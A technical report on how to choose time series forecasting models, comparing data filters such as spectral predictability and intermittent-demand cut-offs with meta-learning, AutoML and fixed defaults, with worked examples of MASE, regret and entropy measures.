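# Choosing a forecasting model: cheap data filters compared with meta-learning and AutoML

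## The choice to be made and four ways to make it

Time series forecasting means predicting the future values of a quantity, such as monthly sales, hourly electricity demand or a daily exchange rate, from its past values. A forecaster can choose among dozens of models, from one-line formulas to neural networks with billions of parameters, and no model is the most accurate on every series. Trying them all takes time and computing power, but a poor choice makes the forecasts less accurate. Several procedures exist for choosing a model, and in this report *selector* means any of them.

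### The task and the candidates

A forecasting task starts from a history, the values observed so far. The last observed date is the forecast origin, and the horizon is the number of future steps to predict. The horizon depends on what the forecast is for. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, sets a horizon of 168 steps for hourly energy demand but 30 for daily retail sales. Some tasks also supply covariates, other variables related to the target, such as prices or the weather.

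The best model can depend on whether the task is to forecast one series or thousands. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares methods on the monthly transactions of a marketplace for field technicians. The company's existing formula takes last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting the market total, but 23rd of 25 at forecasting 1,887 customers individually. The customers' separate swings mostly cancel in the total, leaving a smooth seasonal curve that almost any method can fit.

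The simplest candidates need no fitting. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last seasonal cycle, so the forecast for next December is last December's figure. On some data these are very hard to beat. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) compares models on a simulated random walk, a series in which each step is pure chance. The naive forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for a neural network, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 1.01 for a random forest.

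Three classical families of models fit a few parameters to one series at a time. Exponential smoothing, or ETS (for error, trend and seasonality), forecasts from weighted averages of past values that give older values less weight. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict the next value, or the next change, from recent values and recent forecast errors. Theta, in its standard form, averages a straight-line trend with an exponential smoothing forecast. In *Forecasting*, a review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) still rate ARIMA and exponential smoothing as valuable, partly because simple methods are less prone to fitting noise.

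Other models learn from many series together. Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and usually takes recent values and calendar variables as inputs. The neural network DLinear is little more than two linear maps, one for the trend and one for the remainder. PatchTST, also a neural network, is a transformer that processes a series in short segments. Both are typical *specialists*, models trained on the user's own series. *The Complexity Router* (2026), for example, trained each specialist once per dataset, on all the series in it.

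A *pretrained model*, also known as a time-series foundation model, has already been trained on a large collection of outside series. The user supplies a history and gets a forecast with no further training, which is called *zero-shot* use. According to *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), a local model such as ARIMA has one set of parameters per series, a global model such as PatchTST has one set per dataset, and a pretrained model uses the same set for all datasets. Current families include TiRex-2, Toto 2.0 and Chronos-2, which *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) selected from the frontier of accuracy and speed on the fev-bench leaderboard. Another is Google's TimesFM-3, which *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares with automatic versions of ARIMA and ETS.

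### Measuring the error

An error in dollars cannot be averaged with an error in megawatts. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to get round this. It divides the forecast's error by the error that a naive forecast makes inside the history. In the seasonal version that Shchur and colleagues use, for a single series,

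MASE = (mean of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the horizon) ÷ (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history),

where y is the actual value, ŷ the forecast and m the number of steps in a seasonal cycle.

Suppose quarterly sales are 100, 120, 140 and 110 in one year and 106, 124, 150 and 114 in the next. The year-on-year changes are 6, 4, 10 and 4, and their mean, 6, is the denominator of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). If a model forecasts 109 and 127 for the next two quarters and actual sales are 112 and 133, its errors are 3 and 6. Their mean is 4.5, so the model's MASE is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the sales from the same quarters a year earlier, 106 and 124. Its errors are 6 and 9, so its MASE is 7.5 ÷ 6 = 1.25.

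The seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of exactly 1 on the history, but its MASE on the test period can be higher or lower because that period can be harder or easier to forecast. Across the customers in Islam and Mohammed's study, the plain seasonal naive forecast averaged 1.235, against 1.035 for automatic ETS and 0.926 for the pretrained TimesFM 2.5. MASE becomes unreliable when the history hardly changes from one cycle to the next, because the denominator then approaches zero. This can happen with products that sell only occasionally.

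The forecaster has to choose a model before the future values are known, so the errors must come from past data. A *backtest* fits a model to the earlier part of the history and scores it on the later part. With only one split, an outlier or a sudden shift in level near the split can make a poor model look good. The usual remedy is a rolling origin, which repeats the test from successive points in the history. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) gives an example with 25 observations and a horizon of three. The forecaster fits the model to observations 1 to 15, forecasts 16 to 18 and records the errors, then adds observation 16 to the history, refits the model and forecasts 17 to 19. The eighth origin yields forecasts for 23 to 25, which gives the forecaster eight errors for each of the three steps ahead. The history can grow at each step, or the forecaster can drop the oldest observation each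 time to keep its length constant.

Models trained across many series need extra care here. Islam and Mohammed retrained theirs at each of eight cutoffs, because training once on the full data would have put the test months in the training set.

A backtest can be used to estimate future error and to pick a model, but the best design for one purpose may not be the best for the other. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) compares backtest designs using ten neural architectures on 11 datasets, with 30% of the series kept out of training to imitate new products or customers that appear later. Backtests that held out only the latest part of each series estimated the true error slightly more accurately, but those that also held out whole series led to more accurate final forecasts because they tended to select models that work well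 on unfamiliar series.

### Rice's problem and four ways to solve it

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice formalized this kind of choice as the algorithm selection problem. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015), which presents a benchmark library for such problems, starts from a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms and a performance measure m. The aim is to find a mapping s from instances to algorithms that gives the best expected value of m(i, s(i)) over the instances i. In practice the mapping usually works from features, a short list of measurements of the instance. For forecasting, the instance is a series with a horizon, the algorithms are the candidate models, m might be MASE, and the features might include the length of the series and the strength of its seasonal pattern. Computing features also takes time, which Bischl and colleagues count against the selector.

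Whether such a mapping helps is an empirical question. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (Li, Li and Kang, 2023) cites the no-free-lunch theorem to support the claim that no model is best on all series. *Automated Algorithm Selection*, a survey by Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), calls this a common mistake, because for search problems the theorem strictly applies only when arbitrary problems are allowed, and the problems people care about are far from arbitrary. The survey's position seems safer for forecasting too. Different models do well on different series, but forecasters have to measure how large the differences are on their own series.

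Four procedures are in common use.

- A *data filter* shortlists models from measurements of the series alone, before any candidate is trained or run. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator*, propose one that needs a single number, which is high when a few frequencies dominate the series.
- A *meta-learner* is a model trained on records of which forecasting methods did well on which past series. Building it means running every candidate on a reference collection, measuring the features of each series, and fitting a model that links features to errors. For a new series it needs only the features. Some meta-learners output weights instead of one choice; Li and colleagues describe FFORMA, a 2020 system that turns 42 features into weights for nine methods.
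- *AutoML*, or automated machine learning, fits many models and settings to the data at hand, compares them on held-back data, and keeps or combines the best. It needs no records from other series, but it pays for its comparisons anew on each dataset.
- A *fixed default* is one model used for everything, which nowadays often means a strong pretrained model. Kerschke and colleagues call the choice of such a model per-set selection, since it looks for the best algorithm for a whole set of problems and needs no features.

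The distinction between a data filter and a meta-learner is less sharp than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues rate their filter as fast, meta-learning as slow and AutoML as very slow. These ratings are fair for someone applying a finished filter, but they leave out the work of building it. To set the filter's thresholds, the researchers took published leaderboard results for 51 models on 28 datasets, which someone had already run, and plotted how the gaps between model families changed with the property the filter measures. This is like training a meta-learner with one input, except that a person read the thresholds off a curve instead of having an algorithm fit them. Li and colleagues also draw the boundary loosely, as their history of meta-learning for forecasting includes a 1992 system by Fred Collopy and J. Scott Armstrong that consisted of 99 rules over 18 features.

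A data filter is in effect a meta-learner with very few inputs and preset thresholds. People who adopt one don't have to build it themselves, but they rely on the models and datasets that someone else happened to use.

### Scoring the selector

A selector must be scored separately from the models it chooses between. The *hit rate* is the share of series on which it picks the model that turns out best. *Regret* is the error of the chosen model minus the error of the best available one, usually averaged over series. The *oracle* is an imaginary selector that always picks the best model, so its regret is zero. The *single best model* is the one with the lowest average error over all past series. A selector must beat using that model on every series to be worth using.

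The invented MASE figures below cover three models and four series. Each selector's column gives the model it picks and the resulting error.

| Series | ETS | DLinear | Pretrained | Selector A | Selector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | ETS, 0.70 | Pretrained, 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | DLinear, 0.84 | Pretrained, 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.04 | ETS, 1.00 | ETS, 1.00 |
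| 4 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.96 | ETS, 2.00 | Pretrained, 0.96 |
| Mean MASE | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.135 | 0.89 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Mean regret | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.015 |

Selector A finds the best model on three series out of four, and its average error is still much worse than Selector B's, because its one miss is on the series where the models differ most. B's two misses cost 0.04 and 0.02. The same thing happens among the fixed choices: ETS is most often the best model and has the worst average. The single best model here is the pretrained one, at 0.90, and the oracle averages 0.875. (In real use the single best model has to come from earlier series, not from the ones under test.)

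The complaint is old. Hyndman and Koehler left out measures of how often one method beats another because such counts don't show the size of the errors. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), which calls the hit rate the optimal selection rate, also counts high-regret choices for much the same reason.

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) shows the same effect in real selectors. Its task is predicting which students will drop out of online courses, not forecasting, but the selection problem is the same. Three trained selectors agreed with the oracle on 36%, 51% and 51% of cases. Their regret, defined there as the share of cases in which a selector picked a wrong model although a right one was available, ranged only from 0.089 to 0.101. The single best model beat all three with a regret of 0.059. At least two models were right in 78% of cases, so much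 of the disagreement with the oracle was harmless.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a constant guess would be right. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) sorts 30 datasets into three categories by whether and when classical methods overtake pretrained models as the amount of data grows. A random forest using four easily computed features classified 40% of the datasets correctly. Pretrained models dominated on 16 of the 30, so always guessing that category would have been right 53.3% of the time.

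A filter that returns a shortlist scores a hit when the best model is on the list. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) tests shortlists of three models. An overall leaderboard included the best model in 65.4% of cases. The best alternative, which scores models separately for data features such as multiple seasonal cycles, raised that to 68.7%. Because the baseline was already high, a filter adds less than its raw hit rate suggests.

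Selection can improve on the single best model by at most the gap between that model and the oracle. Bischl and colleagues report that in a 2014 contest for programs that solve logic puzzles, the best of 35 programs solved 77% of 300 problems, and that picking the right program for each problem would have solved 92%. Kerschke and colleagues grade selectors by the share of the gap they close, and report that the best selectors close 25% to 96% of it on problems of that general kind. In the table above, Selector B closes 40% of the gap (0.01 out of 0.025), and Selector A does worse than the single best model.

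Such percentages depend on the baseline. The selection rule that Islam and Mohammed evaluated closed 55% of the gap between doing nothing and choosing with hindsight, and 64.7% when they replayed a rule of this kind on public retail data from the M5 forecasting competition. Because the baseline is doing nothing rather than using the single best model, a rule can improve on it substantially and still do worse than one well-chosen model applied to every customer.

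## Measuring a series before any model is fitted

Data filters and meta-learners both start by measuring a series' history. The six measurements in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* took less than a minute per dataset. These measurements should use only values up to the forecast origin. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured whole datasets because the benchmark's train-test splits were not public. That works for describing a benchmark, but someone choosing a model for next month does not yet have next month's values to measure.

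### Length, zeros and demand sizes

Length comes first because every other measurement is less reliable on a short series. The count should start at the first real observation. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (Zhao and Ma, 2025) strips the leading zeros from Walmart sales series before measuring them. For seasonal data, the number of complete cycles matters more than the number of observations. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (Feistel, Domagk and colleagues, 2026) fits its models to 105 weekly readings from the German power grid, which cover only two years, the minimum needed to see a yearly pattern repeat.

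Products that sell only occasionally need three more numbers. Take a spare part with monthly sales of 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0, 0 and 8. Eight of the 12 months are zero, so the share of zeros is 0.67. The average gap between demands is the number of periods divided by the number of periods with a sale, here 12 ÷ 4 = 3 months. The squared coefficient of variation shows how much the size of a sale varies:

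CV² = (standard deviation ÷ mean)², over the nonzero values only.

The four sales have a mean of 5 and a variance of 3.5, so CV² = 3.5 ÷ 25 = 0.14. Sales of this part are rare but similar in size. Including the zeros by mistake would give 2.42, which mixes the timing of sales with their size.

A zero can mean that there was no demand, that the product was out of stock or that a sensor failed. One ride-hailing series in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* contained about 200 hours of zero padding from the COVID period. Removing every constant stretch of two or more seasonal cycles cut the series from 541 points to 329.

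### Seasonality, trend and smoothness

STL (seasonal and trend decomposition using loess, a local smoothing method) splits a series into a trend T, a repeating seasonal pattern S and a remainder R. The strength of each pattern is the share of variance that disappears when STL takes the pattern out:

seasonal strength = max(0, 1 − Var(R) ÷ Var(S + R))

trend strength = max(0, 1 − Var(R) ÷ Var(T + R))

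If the detrended series S + R has a variance of 16 and the remainder R has a variance of 4, the seasonal strength is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* reports a seasonal strength of 0.99 for an hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition and 0.00 for daily exchange rates. The forecaster must supply the cycle length, so hourly electricity demand, which has a daily and a weekly cycle, needs a separate calculation for each.

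Estimates of seasonal strength are too high on short series. In 24 months of pure noise, averaging the two Januaries, the two Februaries and so on gives 12 monthly means that explain, on average, 11/23 of the variance, so the noise has a seasonal strength of about 0.48. With ten years of data this drops to 11/119, or 0.09. STL can fit even more of the noise, because it lets the seasonal pattern change from year to year. The seasonal window setting controls how fast the pattern can change. Its default is 11 in feasts' *feat_stl* (2024), an R function, and software with a different default can give a different strength for the same series.

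Seasonal autocorrelation is a useful second opinion. It is the correlation between the series and itself one cycle of m steps earlier:

rₘ = Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₋ₘ − ȳ) ÷ Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean and the upper sum starts at t = m + 1. On pure noise rₘ stays within ±1.96 ÷ √n about 95% of the time. For 48 months that band is ±0.28, so a value of 0.2 is no evidence of a season. This measurement runs too low on short series, because the upper sum has fewer terms than the lower one. A perfectly repeating pattern scores only 0.5 on two cycles and 0.75 on four. A trend raises the correlation at every lag, so the forecaster should first remove the trend or difference the series, which means replacing each value with its change from the previous one. Li and colleagues describe further summaries, such as the sum of the first ten squared autocorrelations, and some of the feature libraries that meta-learners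 use contain thousands.

The noise ratio compares changes with levels:

σᵣ = SD(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) ÷ SD(yₜ)

The name of the ratio σᵣ is a little misleading. For a stationary series, one whose mean, variance and correlations stay constant over time, σᵣ is about √(2(1 − r₁)), where r₁ is the correlation between neighboring values. The ratio therefore carries the same information as r₁. White noise, a series of unrelated random values, has a ratio of 1.41. A series that alternates between 1 and −1 is perfectly predictable, yet it has a ratio of 2, the highest possible. A low ratio, such as the exchange rates' 0.05, means that the series is smooth, but its next move may still be unpredictable.

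### Spectral entropy and Ω by hand

The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies, from one that completes a single cycle over the whole history to one that reverses at every step. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variation is spread across these frequencies, and spectral predictability, Ω, converts that entropy into a score between 0 and 1. Wang, Yang and colleagues compute Ω as follows.

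1. Subtract the mean and multiply the series by a Hann taper, a bell-shaped curve that falls to zero at both ends.
2. Apply a fast Fourier transform and square the size of each component to get its power Pₖ, for k = 1 to K, where K is half the length of the series.
3. Divide each power by the total to get shares pₖ.
4. Compute the spectral entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.
5. Compute Ω = 1 − H ÷ log K. The divisor is the entropy of a perfectly even spectrum.

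Suppose there are four frequencies with power shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In natural logarithms, the large share contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each small one 0.23, so H = 0.94. The maximum is log 4 = 1.39, and Ω = 1 − 0.94 ÷ 1.39 = 0.32. The result is the same whichever frequency has the large share.

Published formulas for Ω use different divisors. *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)* (Goerg, 2012) introduced Ω with a divisor of log 2π, which is correct for a continuous spectrum from −π to π, but its estimate for actual data divides by the logarithm of the number of frequencies. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (Wang, Klee and Roos, 2025), a study from Amazon, combines log 2π with a sum over separate frequencies. Since 2π is about 6.3, that version can go negative once there are more than six frequencies, and white noise with 500 frequencies would score about −2.38.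 The paper's entropy formula also lacks its minus sign. Its published averages all lie between 0.24 and 0.40, so the code presumably used a different calculation, but anyone who implements the printed formulas will get meaningless scores.

### White noise and random walks

White noise has a flat spectrum in theory, so its Ω should be zero, but in practice it is higher. The measured power at each frequency scatters around its true level as if drawn from an exponential distribution, and a longer series adds more frequencies without reducing the scatter. This scatter puts the spectrum's entropy about 0.42 (one minus Euler's constant, 0.577) below log K, so the Ω of white noise is roughly 0.42 ÷ log K, which is 0.14 with 20 frequencies and 0.07 with 500. Halving Ω requires squaring the number of frequencies, so even 250,000 frequencies only reduce it to 0.03.

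Goerg reduces the problem by averaging the spectra of overlapping segments before computing the entropy. Zhao and Ma instead compare each series with pure noise of the same length. They used 1,941 days of Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition. Only 496 of the 3,049 products (16.3%) scored above the noise, compared with 66 of the 70 series that each cover one department in one store.

The error is more serious for a random walk, whose power falls roughly with the square of the frequency. With 500 frequencies, the slowest one has 61% of the power and the slowest three have 83%. The entropy is then 1.62 out of a possible 6.21, and Ω is 0.74, which suggests a very predictable series. Yet little beats the naive forecast on a random walk, as Hewamalage and colleagues showed by simulation. Ω is high because it measures how concentrated the power is, and a random walk's slow movements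 concentrate it about as much as a regular cycle does.

Goerg defines Ω only for stationary series, so it does not strictly apply to a random walk, although the software still returns a number. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) lists non-stationary data among the weaknesses of entropy measures in general, along with a poor match to squared error over several steps.

Exchange rates are a real example. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* reports that their spectral entropy is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of the lowest among 30 datasets. This is equivalent to an Ω of 0.82. The best classical forecast repeated the last five trading days and had a MASE of 1.615, against 1.742 for the best zero-shot model.

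A simple precaution is to compute Ω on both the levels and the changes. The changes of a random walk are white noise, so its score drops from 0.74 to 0.07. A series with a strong cycle usually keeps a clear peak.

### How preparation changes the score

Two people can get quite different values of Ω from the same series, depending on what they do before the Fourier transform.

*Detrending.* Without a taper, a straight line and a random walk have almost the same spectrum and both score about 0.74, although only the line is trivial to extrapolate. Subtracting a fitted line removes the trend, but a random walk keeps most of its slow swings and still scores high. Wang, Klee and Roos detrend their series, while Wang, Yang and colleagues only subtract the mean, so a cutoff from one study should not be applied to the other.

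Differencing a series, which means taking the changes between consecutive values, multiplies its power by a factor that rises from almost 0 at the slowest frequency to 4 at the fastest. This is why differencing exposes the random walk. Differencing white noise creates structure and, with 500 frequencies, raises Ω from 0.07 to about 0.12.

*Tapering.* The Fourier transform treats the history as if it repeated forever, so an incomplete cycle causes a jump where the end meets the beginning, and power leaks into other frequencies. Without a taper, a pure sine wave over 1,000 observations scores 1.00 if it completes exactly 100 cycles but about 0.75 if it completes 100.5. With a Hann taper, it scores about 0.86 in both cases. But the taper gives almost no weight to the latest observations, which are often the most relevant for a forecast.

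To save time, Wang, Yang and colleagues truncated every series in their large benchmark to 4,096 steps. That covers 11 years of daily data but only 171 days of hourly data. In the hourly series, half a yearly cycle looks like a trend.

Wang, Klee and Roos consider Ω stable from about 100 observations, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend more than 1,000. White noise scores about 0.11 at 100 observations and 0.07 at 1,000, so 100 observations seem enough only for comparing series of equal length. When Wang, Klee and Roos replaced randomly chosen values in synthetic series with zeros, Ω fell sharply for predictable series and rose slightly for unpredictable ones. They suggest comparing a series with noise that has the same length and share of zeros.

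### Permutation entropy and the Lyapunov exponent

Permutation entropy uses only the order of neighboring values. The forecaster takes every run of m consecutive values, notes which is smallest, next smallest and so on, and finds the share p(π) of each ordering π:

PE = −Σ p(π) log p(π) ÷ log(m!)

Feistel and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. A steadily rising series scores 0 and white noise scores 1. With m = 3, a random walk scores 0.97, so this measure avoids the error in Ω. However, it does not distinguish small swings from large ones. A weighted version gives more influence to runs with larger swings.

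The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly similar situations drift apart. The forecaster looks for two stretches of the history that nearly match and compares the distance between them, δ₀, with the distance Δt steps later:

λ = (1 ÷ Δt) × log(δ(Δt) ÷ δ₀), averaged over many pairs.

If a gap of 0.01 grows to 0.08 in three steps, λ = log 8 ÷ 3 = 0.69, so the gap doubles at every step. A positive value suggests chaos, where small differences soon ruin a forecast. Wang, Klee and Roos recommend at least 100 observations for each value in a stretch and no more than 70% zeros, because series with more than about 80% zeros can falsely appear stable. The exponent and Ω can also give conflicting results. Some of the benchmark datasets that Wang, Yang and colleagues measured scored high on both, since a series can have a strong rhythm and still be chaotic in its details.

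### How well the scores track forecast error

Wang, Klee and Roos computed Ω and the Lyapunov exponent for daily and weekly M5 sales series at four levels (total, category, department and product). Zhao and Ma count 3 categories, 7 departments and 3,049 products in M5, so there are up to 3,060 series at each frequency, including the total. The table gives the averages of both measures.

| Level | Ω, daily | Ω, weekly | Exponent, daily | Exponent, weekly |
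|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.374 | 0.394 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Category | 0.358 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Department | 0.339 | 0.333 | 0.051 | 0.169 |
| Product | 0.246 | 0.264 | 0.833 | 0.231 |

They then used subsets of the data to train several models, including ETS, Chronos (a pretrained model) and a tree-style model that uses recent values. They scored the forecasts by weighted absolute percentage error, which is the total absolute error divided by total sales. Higher Ω correlated with lower error, and higher exponents with higher error, both with a strength of about 0.9.

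This correlation is limited evidence. Wang, Klee and Roos do not report how many points it is based on, and the points span levels from the grand total to single products. Totals are smoother than single products and easier to forecast, so almost any measure that changes with the level of aggregation, such as the share of zeros, would correlate strongly with error. A planner sorting 3,049 products needs the correlation among products, which the study does not include.

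The comparison of daily and weekly data is also weak. Wang, Klee and Roos conclude that weekly totals make products significantly easier to forecast, partly because Ω rises from 0.246 to 0.264. But a weekly series has a seventh as many points, and if the score was scaled by log K, the shorter length alone would raise the Ω of pure noise from about 0.06 to 0.09, which is a larger increase than the one they report.

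Studies with more comparable series found weaker links. In four experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues, the correlation between Ω and squared error was −0.72 on synthetic data, −0.68 on energy generation, −0.75 on traffic and −0.38 on heart rates from Fitbit wristbands. The samples were small, from 18 to 42 points.

Feistel and colleagues tested eight models on 2,807 series. Their two best measurements were the crest factor and SVD entropy, out of a set that included spectral and permutation entropy. The crest factor is the largest absolute value divided by the root mean square. To get SVD entropy, they put overlapping triples of values into the rows of a matrix and computed the entropy of its singular values, which is low when one pattern accounts for most of the matrix. SVD entropy had a rank correlation of at least 0.76 with the symmetric percentage error, and the crest factor had one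 of at least 0.68. Both correlated only weakly with MASE.

The likely reason is that both measurements depend on the level of the series. Adding 1,000 to every value pushes SVD entropy towards 0, the crest factor towards 1 and the percentage error towards 0, but leaves MASE unchanged. A measurement can look excellent under one error measure and poor under another, so users should check it against the error measure they care about.

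Measurements of past data cannot predict a sudden change in a series. One voltage series in the same study had low SVD entropy and a low crest factor, but its percentage error was 101% because the grid changed during the test period. Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series*, tested this more systematically by training a weather model at one location and using it at another. The correlation between the spectral score of the training data and forecasting performance was −0.10. It rose to 0.53 when they computed the score on data from both locations, but a forecaster facing a sudden change would not yet have data from after the change.

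Ω also does not depend on the forecast horizon or on what the forecaster knows, such as the promotion calendar. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) therefore defines forecastability separately for each horizon and each set of available information, as the mutual information between that information and the future value. This measure need not decrease steadily as the horizon grows. In many series it is concentrated at seasonal lags, so the value 12 months ahead can be easier to predict than the value six months ahead.

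### Difficulty is not the same as model ranking

A measurement helps you choose between models only if it tracks the difference between their errors. Suppose model A has a MASE of 0.6 on high-Ω series and 1.0 on low-Ω series, while model B has 0.7 and 1.1. Ω predicts the error of both models perfectly, but it doesn't help you choose between them, because A's error is always 0.1 lower.

Most of the evidence above is only about how hard a series is to forecast. Wang, Klee and Roos write that their analysis cannot determine which model does best at which level of forecastability. Feistel and colleagues found the same pattern of correlations for all eight of their models, so their measurements are good warnings of a poor forecast but don't help to choose between models. They leave model selection to future work.

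Different models can win on series with nearly identical scores. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* reports a spectral entropy of 0.18 for both the exchange rates and ETTm2, a set of readings from an electricity transformer. The naive forecast won on the exchange rates, but on ETTm2 the best pretrained model had an error a third lower than the best classical method (0.824 against 1.239). Seasonal strength would separate the two, at 0.00 for the exchange rates and 0.63 for ETTm2. But high seasonal strength doesn't always mean a pretrained model will win, since the naive forecast also won on a solar power series with a strength of 0.91 and an entropy of 0.17.

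The same researchers found that classical methods caught up with pretrained models soonest on less noisy series. The six datasets on which classical methods caught up earliest had a median noise ratio of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for those on which pretrained models stayed ahead throughout. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that pretraining would help little on noisy series.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the gap directly and found that the advantage of zero-shot models grew with Ω. The rank correlation was 0.56 for the advantage over deep-learning models trained on the data and 0.23 for the advantage over statistical models. Both are weaker than the correlation of −0.65 between Ω and the error itself. They based their thresholds for choosing a model on the weaker relationship between Ω and the advantage.

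## Shortlisting by published thresholds

A published threshold lets a forecaster choose a method or a shortlist directly from a measurement, without first studying how models behave on that kind of series. Wang, Yang and colleagues proposed their rule for Ω recently. Two older rule sets, one for yearly data and one for products that sell only occasionally, have a longer record of tests against simple alternatives.

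### Ninety-nine rules for yearly data

Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, developed most of their rules by recording five forecasting experts as they thought aloud about six series. The rules set weights for four models instead of picking one: the naive forecast, a straight line fitted to the history, and two kinds of exponential smoothing with a trend.

The analyst first describes the series with 18 features. Software calculates some of them, such as whether the trend is statistically significant. The analyst judges others from a plot, such as whether the last value looks unusual, or from knowledge of the subject, such as whether outside forces are likely to push the series up or down. The rules then build a short-range model and a long-range model, and shrink the long-range trend where the evidence for it is weak. Finally, they blend the two models, giving the long-range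 one more weight at longer horizons.

A strike reduced General Motors' annual sales by 20% in 1970, the last year in the historical data. Collopy and Armstrong marked that value as unusual, and the rule for unusual last values changed the forecast substantially.

They tuned the rules on 36 yearly series from a forecasting competition and tested them on 90 others in three rounds, retuning between rounds. The rules' median percentage error was 13% lower than that of an equally weighted average of standard methods for forecasts one year ahead, and 42% lower for forecasts six years ahead. The rules did best on series with clear trends, little noise and known outside forces. When the outside forces were unknown, the rules did about as well as the equally weighted average.

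The results therefore depended partly on the analyst. When Collopy and Armstrong independently described 36 series, they agreed on the outside forces for 81% of them and on the form of growth (additive or multiplicative) for 75%. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) expanded the list to 28 features in a handbook chapter also called *Rule-Based Forecasting*. Some of these features have fixed thresholds. A trend counts as significant if its t-statistic is above 2, and a series counts as uncertain if its coefficient of variation around the trend is above 0.2.

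In *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, Gardner (1999) tested exponential smoothing with a trend that flattens out over the horizon as a single model for the same 90 series. Its median error one year ahead, averaged over the three rounds, was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% for the 99 rules. Six years ahead the rules were better, at 11.9% against 14.8%. Gardner removed misleading early data from some series by eye, but this made little difference to the overall error. Collopy and Armstrong had compared their rules with averages and naive forecasts, which were easier to beat than one well-chosen default, at least at short horizons.

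### Two cut-offs for products that sell occasionally

Demand is intermittent when many periods have no sales. Ordinary exponential smoothing then gives forecasts that are too high on average just after a sale, because each sale pushes the forecast up. Croston's method, from 1972, smooths the sizes of the sales and the intervals between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval to get the forecast per period.

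This method has a bias of its own, because dividing by an uncertain number inflates the result on average. If the estimated interval is equally likely to be two or four months, it averages three, but 1/2 and 1/4 average 0.375, which is more than 1/3. The Syntetos-Boylan Approximation (SBA) corrects for this by multiplying Croston's forecast by 1 − α/2, where α is the weight that the smoothing gives to the newest observation. For the spare part in the earlier example, whose sales averaged 5 units and came three months apart on average, Croston's method forecasts 1.67 units a month, and SBA with an α of 0.1 forecasts 1.58.

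*On the categorization of demand patterns* (Syntetos, Boylan and Croston, 2005) proposed a data filter that chooses between such methods using two measurements: the average interval between demands (p) and the squared coefficient of variation of the demand sizes (CV²).

| Average interval, p | CV² of demand sizes | Category | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 or less | 0.49 or less | Smooth | Croston |
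| 1.32 or less | Above 0.49 | Erratic | SBA |
| Above 1.32 | 0.49 or less | Intermittent | SBA |
| Above 1.32 | Above 0.49 | Lumpy | SBA |

The spare part, with p = 3 and CV² = 0.14, counts as intermittent, so the filter picks SBA.

Syntetos derived the cut-offs algebraically, not from test results, in a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand* (2001). The expected squared error of each method has three parts: the variance of demand, the variance of the estimate, and the square of the bias. The first part is the same for both methods, so it cancels. If α is small and μ is the average size of a demand, the other parts differ roughly as follows.

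- Croston's forecast is too high by (α/2) × μ(p − 1)/p².
- SBA's forecast is too low by (α/2) × μ/p².
- SBA's variance is Croston's variance multiplied by (1 − α/2)².

Combining these, SBA has the lower expected error when

CV² > 2/p − 3/2.

If every demand had the same size, CV² would be 0 and the methods would perform equally well at p = 4/3 (about 1.33). If there were a demand in every period, p would be 1 and they would perform equally well at CV² = 0.5. The thesis formulas, which do not assume a small α, give 1.32 and 0.49. These values are the two ends of the curve along which the methods perform equally well, and the scheme uses them as fixed cutoffs for p and CV².

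Inside that box the filter sometimes picks the wrong method. At p = 1.2 the curve is at 0.17, so a product with a CV² of 0.3 should get SBA, but the filter assigns it Croston's method. Syntetos knew that neither method was better throughout the box and left the exact boundary to later work.

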